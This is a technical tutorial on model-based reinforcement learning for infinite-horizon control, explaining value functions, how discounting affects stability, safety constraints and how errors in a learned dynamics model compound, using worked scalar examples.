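# Model-based reinforcement learning for infinite-horizon control: learning value functions from a learned model, and the safety risks of model error

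## The controller, its model and its value function

Model-based reinforcement learning is a method for controlling a system without a complete description of how it works. The controller tries actions and records what happens. It then fits a function, called a dynamics model, to these records to predict the system's next state from its current state and the action taken. The controller uses this model instead of the real system to search for actions that yield high reward over time. Typical applications are robots, vehicles and chemical plants.

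In infinite-horizon control, the task has no scheduled end. A walking robot has to stay upright and a reactor has to hold its temperature for as long as they run, so the controller cannot add up the consequences of an action to the last step. Instead, it uses a value function, which estimates the long-term reward from each state. The controller computes this function from a learned model, so errors in the model carry over into the value function and affect the controller's actions. As a result, the robot can fall or the reactor can exceed its temperature limit even when the controller predicts success.

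### The control loop

At each time step, the controller observes the state s, the set of variables that describe the system, such as positions, speeds or temperatures. It then chooses an action a using a rule called the policy. The system moves to a new state s′, and the controller receives a reward or incurs a cost. Reward and cost differ only in sign. Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise reward, while control engineers minimise cost and write x for the state and u for the action. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, traces the u to the Russian *upravleniye*, "control".

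The state has to contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A single photograph of a pendulum is not enough, because it shows the angle but not the speed.

The designer often writes the reward as a formula, which makes the dynamics, or how the system responds to actions, the main thing to learn. Reinforcement learning describes the dynamics as a probability distribution over next states, p(s′ | s, a), while control theory uses a fixed function plus a disturbance, s′ = f(s, a) + η (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). The designer may know part of f from physics and learn the rest from data.

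### The value function and the Bellman equation

Fix a policy and start the system in state s. The value function is the total reward to expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything random, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so bounded rewards give a finite value even though the task never ends. This sum is also called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts fifty times a second. The horizon is not a sharp cut-off, because a delayed reward can still outweigh the discount if it is large enough (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Value Functions*). With γ = 1, the sum stays finite only if the costs die away, for instance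 because the controller brings the system to rest at a target where there is no further cost.

Nobody can add up an infinite series separately for every state, and the Bellman equation removes the need. Take the first reward out of the sum and a factor γ out of the remainder, which leaves r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). The bracket is the original sum again, begun one step later from s′. Its expected value is therefore V(s′), and

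V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy, the best action takes the place of the policy's action:

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] }

If the problem uses costs instead of rewards, the maximum becomes a minimum. V* appears on both sides of the equation, and a standard way to solve for it is value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. This works only when the number of states is small. For a robot with six joints, a grid with a hundred values for each joint angle already has a trillion points, even without including the joint speeds. Practical controllers therefore approximate the value function, usually with a neural network called the critic.

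To train a critic, an algorithm takes one recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, computes the target r + γV(s′) using the critic's current estimate of V(s′), and moves the estimate of V(s) towards that target. Using the critic's own estimate in its training target is called bootstrapping. It lets the algorithm update V(s) without waiting for later rewards, but it also carries errors in V(s′) into V(s).

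### A system small enough to solve exactly

Consider a system with one number as its state:

x′ = 2x + bu, with b = 1

The target is x = 0. Without control, any deviation doubles at every step. The coefficient b measures how strongly the control acts, and a learned model would have to estimate it. Each step costs x² + u², so the controller pays both for being off target and for the effort of correcting, and there is no discounting. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, works through the general version of this problem, whose solution is always a multiple of x². Write V*(x) = Kx² and the Bellman equation becomes

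Kx² = min over u of { x² + u² + K(2x + u)² }

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2Kx/(1 + K). Putting that back into the equation gives K = 1 + 4K/(1 + K), which rearranges to K² − 4K − 1 = 0. The positive root is K = 2 + √5. To two decimals:

V*(x) = 4.24x², u = −1.62x, x′ = 0.38x

Adding up the step costs confirms this. From x = 1, the first step costs 1 + 1.62² = 3.62. Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.38, and the cost is proportional to the deviation squared, so each later step costs 0.146 times the one before. The total is 3.62/(1 − 0.146) = 4.24.

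Value iteration approaches the same answer from below. Starting at K = 0, it produces 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.23, where each value is the lowest possible cost over one more step than the value before it. The early values lead to poor control. A controller that used K = 1 to estimate future cost would choose u = −x, which holds the deviation constant and so incurs the same cost at every step forever.

A policy's Bellman equation can have a solution even when the policy is unstable, so finding a solution does not prove stability. Under the weak policy u = −0.5x, for example, x′ = 1.5x, and both the state and the total cost grow without bound. The Bellman equation for this policy, K = 1.25 + 2.25K, still has the solution K = −1. This solution is meaningless as a cost because a sum of squares cannot be negative. Bertsekas makes the same point about unstable policies in general.

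Under the optimal policy, by contrast, the value falls at every step by exactly that step's cost, from 4.24x² to 0.62x² in the first step. As Vernade and colleagues stress, the optimal value is therefore also a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. Control engineers have long used such functions to prove stability. The value function may not be a Lyapunov function if costs are discounted or b is wrong.

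### What a learned model adds, and what it risks

A controller can manage without a model by learning the value of each action in each state directly from experience, so it never has to predict where an action leads. This takes a lot of data. When Vernade and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used model-free algorithm, on a simulated running robot, it took about 200,000 steps before the robot ran. Collecting that much data takes computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine it causes falls and worn gears.

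A controller with a dynamics model can generate its own experience. It starts from some state, picks an action, uses the model to predict the next state, and repeats. This simulated sequence is called a rollout, though some authors also use the word for runs on the real system. Bertsekas traces the term to backgammon, where Tesauro used it for playing a position out many times and averaging the scores. Rollouts can start from any state and follow any policy, including one that has never been run on the real system. According to *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the main structural difference between a model and a value function is that a value function is tied to the policy it describes, while a model can be used to evaluate others.

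Most later methods follow a pattern called Dyna, which Sutton introduced in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes it as a cycle. The controller acts on the real system, stores the transition, and uses it to update the model and then the value function or policy. It then generates simulated transitions for further updates before acting again.

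Janner reports that in 2019 his own model-based method, which keeps its rollouts short, matched the best model-free algorithms on simulated control benchmarks, often with a tenth of the data. But in 2026 Vernade and colleagues still describe reusing stored real transitions as the dominant practice in reinforcement learning, and add that in complex environments it can equal or beat a learned model.

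The risk is that the controller keeps using a model that is wrong. In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next, so small errors build up. If a model of the scalar system uses 2.02 where the true value is 2, its prediction for the uncontrolled state is off by 1% after one step and by about 10% after ten. Janner shows a 450-step rollout in which a regular, wave-like motion gradually loses its shape. Optimisation makes the problem worse because a search for the best action tends to select actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones.

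A prediction can be uncertain because the system is random or because the model's parameters are not known exactly. Suppose a scalar system follows x′ = 2x + bu + w, where b is unknown and w is a random gust with a typical size of 0.1. A hundred trials with a control of size 1 are enough to estimate b to within about 0.01. Uncertainty about b is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of data and shrinks with more data of the right kind. A thousand steps with the control switched off would leave b as uncertain as it was at the start. No amount of data will shrink the gusts, so the controller has to tolerate them.

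Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the solution of problems through recursive equations like the one above, in the 1950s. Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber independently added learned models in 1990; according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), neither paper cites the other. Schmidhuber used a recurrent neural network as the model, so that errors could flow back through it to the controller. Sutton called the models "ofttimes incorrect" in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen presented PILCO, which used Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. PILCO learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart from 20 seconds of experience, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks it as the most data-efficient method of its kind.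 Deep world models followed from 2018, first from David Ha and Schmidhuber and then in the Dreamer family of Danijar Hafner and colleagues. They take in camera images and predict a compressed internal state, because predicting every pixel would be impractical.

### What counts as unsafe

A learned controller behaves unsafely if the system breaks a limit, becomes unstable, or enters a state from which it will later break a limit whatever the controller does.

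Limits apply to the state, such as the edges of a traffic lane, and to the action, such as the greatest force a motor can deliver. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists both kinds of limit, and stability as a separate safety requirement. A stable system stays close to its target, or returns to it, after a disturbance. For undiscounted problems like the scalar example, Bertsekas uses an equivalent definition in which a policy is stable if its total cost is finite from every starting state. Some authors define safety more broadly. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) also includes "liveliness", roughly the requirement that a system keep making progress, which counts as performance under the narrower definition.

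States from which failure is unavoidable are the hardest to detect, because the failure has not happened yet. For example, a car may still be ten metres from a wall but moving too fast to stop. Massiani and colleagues call the set of remaining states the viability kernel, a term from viability theory. From any state in the kernel, at least one way of acting avoids failure for all time. Once the system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time whatever the controller does.

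The scalar system shows how early that point can come. Suppose the control is at most 1 in magnitude and failure means a deviation greater than 10. From x = 1, the strongest correction just holds the state in place, since 2 − 1 = 1. From x = 1.1, the same correction leads to 1.2, then 1.4, 1.8, 2.6, 4.2, 7.4 and 13.8. The viability kernel therefore ends at 1, but a monitor that only compares the present state with the limit of 10 would raise no alarm until the seventh step. Finding the true boundary requires knowing the dynamics. A model that put b at 1.2 instead of 1 would place the boundary at 1.2, and a controller relying on it would treat 1.1 as recoverable.

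## Choosing the objective for a task that never ends

The optimal controller for the scalar system x′ = 2x + u minimised the plain sum of all future costs. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discounted sum instead, and a third option is the long-run average cost per step. The choice matters for safety because a controller that minimises a discounted cost exactly, with a perfect model, can still be unstable.

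### Discounted sum, plain sum and average

Write ℓ(x, u) for the cost of one step. The discounted Bellman equation is then

V(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + γV(x′) }

The main attraction of discounting is mathematical. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in any state, applying the right-hand side of the equation once leaves them differing by at most γd, because the step cost is the same for both and γ multiplies the rest. With bounded costs, repeating this brings every bounded guess to the same answer, which is the equation's only bounded solution. This shrinking is called contraction, and *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) gives it as a reason discounting is so common in reinforcement learning. Convergence is slow when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, shrinking the gap a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds.

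A discount can also represent a real feature of the task. Zanon and Gros (2021), in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, mention economics and processes that stop at random as examples. If a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step, its expected total cost until then is the discounted sum of its step costs with γ = 0.99.

Without the discount, the equation becomes

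V(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + V(x′) }

The undiscounted sum requires a goal state where the system can rest at no cost. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues chose this objective in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) because the proofs of global stability for infinite-horizon predictive control assume it. However, the Bellman equation does not determine V uniquely. Adding 7 to V in every state raises both sides by 7, so the new function is also a solution. With a discount factor γ, the right-hand side would rise by only 7γ and the equation would no longer hold. The offset does not change which action is best, but V no longer equals the remaining cost, and nothing in the equation stops a bootstrapping critic from drifting.

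Jordana and colleagues therefore require V = 0 at every goal state. During training they sample goal states and add the critic's squared output at those states to the loss. They also build the critic so that its output cannot be negative, which excludes meaningless solutions such as K = −1 for the unstable policy in the scalar example.

Even then, the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) gives an example in which the step cost depends only on control effort. For x′ = 2x + u with step cost u², both V = 0 and V = 3x² satisfy the equation and are zero at the goal. V = 0 is the cost of doing nothing, which lets the state double at every step. The other solution, V = 3x², is the cost of u = −1.5x, the lowest-cost linear policy that brings the system to rest. Value iteration converges to 3x² from any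 positive multiple of x², but if it starts from zero it stays there.

Two conditions rule this out in linear problems with quadratic costs. Some linear policy must be able to stabilise the system, and any deviation that persists must either add to the cost or require control effort. A designer can meet the second condition by putting a small cost on every deviation. Adding 0.01x² to the step cost in Bertsekas's example makes the total cost of doing nothing infinite, and the optimal control is again about −1.5x.

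Steady disturbances rule out the plain sum altogether. If random gusts keep pushing the system off target, the controller pays to correct them for ever and the total is infinite. The average cost per step, ρ, can still be finite. Its Bellman equation is

h(x) + ρ = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[h(x′)] }

where h(x) is the extra cost of starting at x instead of at some reference state. Adding a constant to h again changes nothing, so the designer sets h to zero at the reference state. A single ρ for the whole system also requires, roughly, that the controller can get from any state to any other. If a robot cannot get up once it is on its back, its average depends on where it started. For the scalar system with gusts of typical size 0.1, h(x) = 4.24x² and ρ = 4.24 × 0.1² = 0.042, and the best control is still u = −1.62x.

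The long-run average objective suits a plant that runs for months, where startup losses hardly matter. Its drawback for safety is that any finite one-time penalty averages out to zero, so a policy that crashes once and then runs perfectly scores the same as one that never crashes.

### When the discounted optimum is unstable

With a discount factor in the scalar example, the value is still a multiple of x², V(x) = Kx², and the Bellman equation becomes

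Kx² = min over u of { x² + u² + γK(2x + u)² }

The minimum is at u = −2γKx/(1 + γK), which gives x′ = 2x/(1 + γK). K is the positive root of γK² + (1 − 5γ)K − 1 = 0.

| γ | K | control u | next state x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.84 | −0.92x | 1.08x |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | −x | x |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | −1.58x | 0.42x |
| 1 | 4.24 | −1.62x | 0.38x |

The optimal controller stabilizes the system only when γ is above one third. At γ = 0.3, it lets the state grow by 8% a step, so a deviation of 1 becomes more than 2,000 after a hundred steps. The discounted cost is still only 2.84, because each step's cost is 17% higher than the last while its discount weight is 70% lower.

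*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a linear system with quadratic costs, minimising the discounted cost is the same as minimising the undiscounted cost for a system with both coefficients multiplied by √γ. For γ = 0.3, the system x′ = 2x + u is replaced by x′ = 1.10x + 0.55u. Without control, deviations grow by 10% a step in the substitute system but double in the real one, so a controller strong enough for the substitute can be too weak for the real system. *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors* (2026), which allows separate discounts for state and control, also finds that discounting the control can lead to unbounded states.

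An engineer with a linear model can test stability directly from the eigenvalues of the controlled system. For nonlinear systems, or when the algorithm learns only a value function, the test has to use V. Under the optimal control, the discounted Bellman equation rearranges to

V(x′) − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x, u) ] / γ

V therefore falls, and can serve as a Lyapunov function, wherever the step cost is greater than (1 − γ)V(x). Gaitsgory and colleagues use this to show that the system is stable if V(x) is at most C times the smallest possible step cost at x, with C less than the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). An upper bound on V is enough to check this condition, but the condition is stricter than necessary. In the scalar example, it guarantees stability only for γ above 0.75. In their two-state example, it requires γ above 0.846, although the system is stable down to about 0.311. Replacing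 the smallest possible step cost with the actual one, which includes control effort, lowers the requirement to 0.334.

Raising γ can make a stable system unstable before making it stable again. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-state system that is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable above that. The system is stable without any control, so a controller with γ near zero, which does almost nothing, leaves it stable. With a slightly larger γ, the controller acts enough to destabilise it. The test with the actual step cost guarantees stability only from γ = 0.97, while the paper's new test guarantees it from 0.30.

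*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves "semiglobal practical" stability for general nonlinear systems, assuming that the system is controllable at reasonable cost and that deviations show up in the cost. This means that for any bounded region of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, a γ close enough to 1 brings the system from the region into the neighbourhood. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. For systems with random disturbances, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to a region around the target but may leave it in between. When the dynamics come from a learned model, these results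 apply to the model, and the real system may behave differently.

A learned policy is also never exactly optimal. In *Robust Machine Learning for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems*, Westenbroek (2023) calculates how far a policy's cost can exceed the optimum before stability is no longer guaranteed. The system is stable if C + δ < 1/(1−γ), where the optimal value is at most C times the state cost and the policy's excess cost is at most δ times the state cost. In the scalar example with γ = 0.8, C is 4.06 and the limit is 5, so the policy's cost can be up to 23% above the optimum. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10 and the policy's cost can be more than twice the optimum.

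Raising the discount factor γ can make the optimal controller stabilising, but Westenbroek points out that this usually takes much more data. De Brusse and colleagues instead keep γ fixed and search for the stabilising controller closest to the discounted optimum. In their example, this controller's objective value is less than 0.1% worse than the optimum's.

Westenbroek changes the cost instead. He takes an approximate Lyapunov function W, for instance from a simplified model, and adds its change W(x′) − W(x) to each step's cost. The cost then rewards progress towards the target even when γ = 0. In the scalar example, W = 4.24x² with γ = 0 gives exactly the undiscounted optimum, and W = wx² gives a stable controller for any w above 1. With this cost and γ = 0, Westenbroek used five minutes of data to improve how well a real four-legged robot tracked a desired speed. In simulation, the method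 reached a low tracking error after about 2,000 steps, while a standard cost first reached it after about 24,000. The approach depends on W, and a small γ may not be enough if W can fall only over several steps.

### Termination and truncation

Data collection has to stop at some point, even for a task that never ends. A simulator may reset a walking robot after 1,000 steps, or earlier if it falls. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) calls the fall a termination, after which all future rewards are zero, and the time limit a truncation, after which the task would have continued. The training target is r after a termination and r + γV(s′) after a truncation.

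Many programs store a single "done" flag for both real endings, such as a fall, and time limits, so the critic is trained as if no reward could follow the time limit. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, γ is 0.99, and it never falls. The true value is 100, but with the wrong flag, the target for the last step of each run is 1. Because the robot's pose doesn't include the time step, the same pose can have a target of about 100 at step 10 and 1 at step 1,000, and the critic learns an average of the two.

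Treating the end of a T-step run as a terminal state acts like an extra discount if each state is equally likely to occur at any step of the run. The critic then learns values for γ(1 − 1/T) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the correct value is 100, but the critic learns 91 from runs of 1,000 steps and 50 from runs of 100 steps. Rollouts inside a dynamics model are often much shorter. Five-step rollouts reduce the discount factor to 0.79 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 5. The designer may therefore have chosen a γ large enough for stability while the critic trains with a smaller one.

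The opposite mistake is to treat a fall as a truncation. The critic's own estimate for the fallen robot is then added, though it has no further data from that state, so it may underestimate the harm of falling. If every step carries a penalty and a fall ends the run, falling early minimizes the total penalty. To prevent this, the designer has to make the penalty for a fall at least as large as the penalties it could avoid, which total up to 1/(1−γ) times the largest step penalty. If the time limit is part of the task, the state should include the remaining time.

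### Three ways to state a safety limit

A designer can also discourage violations by adding a penalty to the cost, but Jordana and colleagues object that the weights are tedious to tune and that the result can hardly guarantee safety. The designer can instead keep the limit separate from the reward, as a constraint on the expected total safety cost, the chance of a violation at each step, or the whole future.

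Researchers usually start from a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a safety cost c and a budget d to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here c can be 1 on a step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The total safety cost obeys its own Bellman equation, so a second critic can learn it. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a violation that is certain to happen ten seconds from now adds only 0.007 to that total. Even a budget of 0.1 allows a steady rate of one violation every 1,000 steps, or twenty seconds. The budget also applies to the average over runs, so ten violations in one run out of ten count the same as one violation in every run, if they occur equally early.

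A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step, and later steps count as much as earlier ones. The permitted probability has to be very small. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000, independently at every step. At fifty steps a second, the mean time between violations is 100,000/50 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. An hour has 180,000 steps, so the chance of an hour without a violation is

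(1 − 0.00001)^180,000 ≈ 0.17

If the chance of a violation per step is 1 in a million, the chance of an hour without one rises to 84%. A 99% chance of a year without a violation would require a chance per step of about 6 in a trillion. Real violations tend to come in runs, however. If each run lasts a second and 1 step in 100,000 is in violation, a new run begins only about every 28 hours. Designers therefore need to know how violations cluster, as well as the chance per step, to estimate the risk over an hour of operation.

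The strictest constraint requires the system to stay within its limits for all time. Jordana and colleagues impose the limits at every step and also require the next state to be one from which the controller can keep meeting them, a requirement called recursive feasibility. Recursive feasibility keeps the system inside the viability kernel, but Jordana and colleagues can write down the set of permitted states only for certain kinds of problem. They note that finding the set generally requires approximation when a limit involves both state and control.

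Random disturbances can make a guarantee for all time impossible. In the scalar system with control limited to 1 in magnitude, the viability kernel without disturbances runs from −1 to 1. If disturbances never exceed 0.1 in magnitude, the controller can keep the state between −0.9 and 0.9 forever, since 2 × 0.9 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.9. If they are normally distributed, they have no upper limit, and a large enough one will eventually push the state out of the kernel whatever the controller does. The designer then has to either assume a bound on the disturbances or accept a probability of staying inside over a stated period.

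## Learning the dynamics model and estimating where it is wrong

After choosing an objective, the designer trains a dynamics model on recorded transitions, deciding what the model should predict, what kind of function to use and how to score its predictions in training. The model will still be wrong in places, so the controller also needs an estimate of where.

### What to predict

When sensors measure the whole state, such as joint angles and speeds, the model can predict the next state directly. PILCO instead predicts the change in state, x′ − x, as Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) explain in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. Far from any data, the predicted change returns to zero, so the model predicts that the state stays where it is. If PILCO predicted the next state directly, it would predict a jump to the origin there.

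Camera images are harder to model because most pixels have little to do with the task. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists options including predicting the pixels themselves and predicting a latent state, which is a compressed description of what the images show. A latent model also needs an encoder to infer the latent state from past images and actions. A model can instead predict only the reward and the value.

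| Model class | Input | Output | Training loss | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | State, action | Mean and variance of the change in state | Improbability of the data under the kernel | Few variables, little data, smooth dynamics |
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | State, action | A mean and variance from each network | Negative log-likelihood | Measured states, more data, contact with objects |
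| Recurrent latent model | Past images and actions | Latent state, image, reward | Reconstruction error, plus the gap between predicted and inferred latent states | Camera images |
| Latent model without a decoder | Observation, action | Next latent state, reward, value | Error in each of the three | Control tasks where the full image is not needed |
| Value-only model | Observation, actions | Reward, value | Error in reward and value | Scenes full of detail that does not affect reward |

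### Models of measured states

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the recorded ones. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. For a single input variable, PILCO's kernel is

k(x₁, x₂) = σ_f² exp( −(x₁ − x₂)² / 2ℓ² )

Here σ_f is how much the output varies overall, and the length-scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the output changes much. Training sets these two numbers and a noise level to the values that make the recorded data most probable. Each prediction is a weighted sum of recorded outputs. The method works with very little data, but predictions get slower as the data set grows.

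A neural network's prediction time does not depend on how much data it was trained on. The simplest way to train one is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. The best prediction under this loss is the average next state, which may never occur. Suppose a gust pushes the scalar system to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network learns to predict 0, the target, where V = 4.24x² gives a future cost of zero, but the true expected cost is 4.24.

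A probabilistic network avoids this error by predicting a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. For one variable, its loss, the negative log-likelihood, is

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

apart from constants. If the typical error is 0.2, then σ = 0.2 gives a loss of −2.2. An overconfident σ of 0.05 gives 10.0, and an overcautious σ of 1 gives 0.04. In the gust example, the network learns μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the expected cost is 4.24(μ² + σ²) = 4.24, which is correct. The network still puts most of the probability near 0, where the state never lands. A Gaussian output suits randomness with a single peak.

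Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined five such networks in a method called PETS, because a single network's variance is unreliable away from the data. That variance describes the randomness in the recorded transitions, and for unfamiliar inputs it can take any value, including a very small one. Each network trains on its own copy of the data, resampled with replacement, and so sees about 63% of the distinct transitions. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched the final performance of Soft Actor-Critic with an eighth of the data.

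### Latent models for images

Dreamer uses a recurrent latent model, which Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) describe in *Biased Dreams*. An encoder infers the current latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new image. A transition model predicts the same latent state without the image, and two decoders reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state. The loss adds the decoders' errors to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's and the transition model's distributions, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. In the version that Berger and colleagues tested, the latent state represents a history of 64-by-64-pixel images with 230 numbers. Dreamer trains its critic on rollouts, which need only the transition model and the reward decoder.

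Because of the image decoder, the latent state has to describe whatever the camera sees, such as a moving background. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, leave the decoder out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of the loss:

(r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

The first two terms are the errors in the predicted reward r̂ and the predicted value Q̂, whose target y comes from bootstrapping. The third compares the predicted latent state ẑ′ with z′, the encoder's output for the next real observation. Training treats z′ as fixed because the encoder could otherwise reduce this term by changing its own targets, in the extreme case by mapping every observation to the same point. TD-MPC2 plans its actions with this model. Hansen and colleagues report strong results on 104 simulated tasks with a single set of training settings. They also trained one 317-million-parameter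 network to perform 80 tasks.

### Models trained only to predict value

DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, learns a model that predicts only what its planner uses. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) gives a theoretical basis for this approach. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if Bellman updates give the same results with either model. A model that is value equivalent to the real system can be simpler than that system and use less computation and memory.

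However, a value-equivalent model can be wrong about safety. In the scalar system, x = −1 with no control leads to x′ = −2, which has a value of about 17. A model that predicts x′ = 2 gives the same value, since V depends only on x². If there is an obstacle at −1.5, the real system hits it, but the model predicts no collision. A designer who uses the model to check limits must also train it on the safety cost.

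In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that MuZero, TD-MPC and an older method, IterVAML, use variants of the same loss. The model runs for m steps from a recorded state, and the loss compares the critic's value at the model's final state with a target computed from the real state after m steps. IterVAML uses the critic's value at that real state as the target, while MuZero adds up b further steps of real rewards before bootstrapping. They also prove that these losses are miscalibrated for stochastic models, meaning that a wrong model can have the lowest loss even with unlimited data.

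Suppose that after a push, a robot stays standing 60% of the time, which has a value of 10, and falls 40% of the time, which has a value of 0. The average value is 6. The loss is the squared difference between the value of one outcome drawn from the model and the value of one recorded outcome, so it is 100 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they match. With a correct model, the two outcomes differ 48% of the time because they vary independently, so the average loss is 48. With a model that always predicts a standing robot, they differ only 40% of the time, so the average loss is 40. If the model can only choose probabilities for these two outcomes, training therefore produces a model in which the robot never falls, and the predicted value is 10 instead of 6.

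The cause is an extra term in the expected loss, equal to the variance of the model's predicted values. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance by sampling the model repeatedly, then subtract it. In the example, this lowers the correct model's loss from 48 to 24, while the other model's loss stays at 40.

MuZero also trains its critic with the loss, and there the correction is not enough. Even with a perfect model, 40% of the time the algorithm compares a simulated robot that is standing with a recorded one that has fallen. The critic's values for standing and for lying on the floor then both move towards 6. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and ordinary bootstrapping for the critic.

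Deterministic models avoid the problem because they have no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic latent model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even if the system is random. Adding a latent prediction loss like TD-MPC2's can make that value wrong, because the loss pushes the model towards predicting the average next latent state. As in the gust example, the value of the average state generally differs from the average value over the possible next states. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

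In small random test problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except when the system was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dogs, although the simulator is deterministic.

### Why accurate single steps can give bad rollouts

A model can predict single steps almost perfectly and still be useless for planning. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows this with a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires at three targets, and the white bullseye on each target moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it in the previous image, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the centre will move. It can predict everything else exactly.

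In a rollout, the model draws some bullseye pixels wrongly and then has to predict the next image from one that the game could never produce. No training image resembles it, so the next prediction contains more errors. Within a few steps, the model gives a low probability to the targets still being there. Another model can make the same one-step errors on real images but recover from them and keep the targets in place, so one-step error cannot distinguish the two models.

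Talvitie trains the model to correct its own errors. The algorithm runs the model and the real system from the same state with the same actions. After t steps, the real system is in state s_t and the model is in state z_t. Ordinary training uses the pair (s_t, a_t) as input and s_{t+1} as the target. Talvitie's method keeps the target but uses (z_t, a_t) as input, so the model learns to return to the real trajectory. Talvitie calls the resulting measure hallucinated one-step error. He proves that it gives a tighter bound on the value error than ordinary one-step error if the system is deterministic and the rollout's actions do not depend on the state.

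In the scalar system without control, a model with a coefficient of 2.02 instead of the true 2 predicts 33.6 after five steps from x = 1, while the real state is 32. The next real state is 64, so the training pair has input 33.6 and target 64. Fitting this pair gives a coefficient of 1.90, which is below the true value because it compensates for the model's earlier overestimates.

In Talvitie's experiments with moving bullseyes, ordinary training failed, while training on the model's own predictions produced a good policy. When the bullseyes stood still and the model could represent the game exactly, ordinary training did better. Training on the model's own predictions can also become unstable if the same model handles every step of the rollout, because correcting a large error changes the inputs on which the model trains next and can cause larger errors. Performance fell as training rollouts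 got longer, even though a perfect model was available. Training a separate model for each step prevents this feedback, and keeping the training rollouts short helped in practice.

Random systems are a more basic obstacle. Suppose a coin is tossed once and then stays as it landed. If the real coin lands heads and the simulated one lands tails, the next training pair has tails as input and heads as the target. This happens half the time that the simulated coin shows tails, so even a perfect model would start to learn that a resting coin can turn over.

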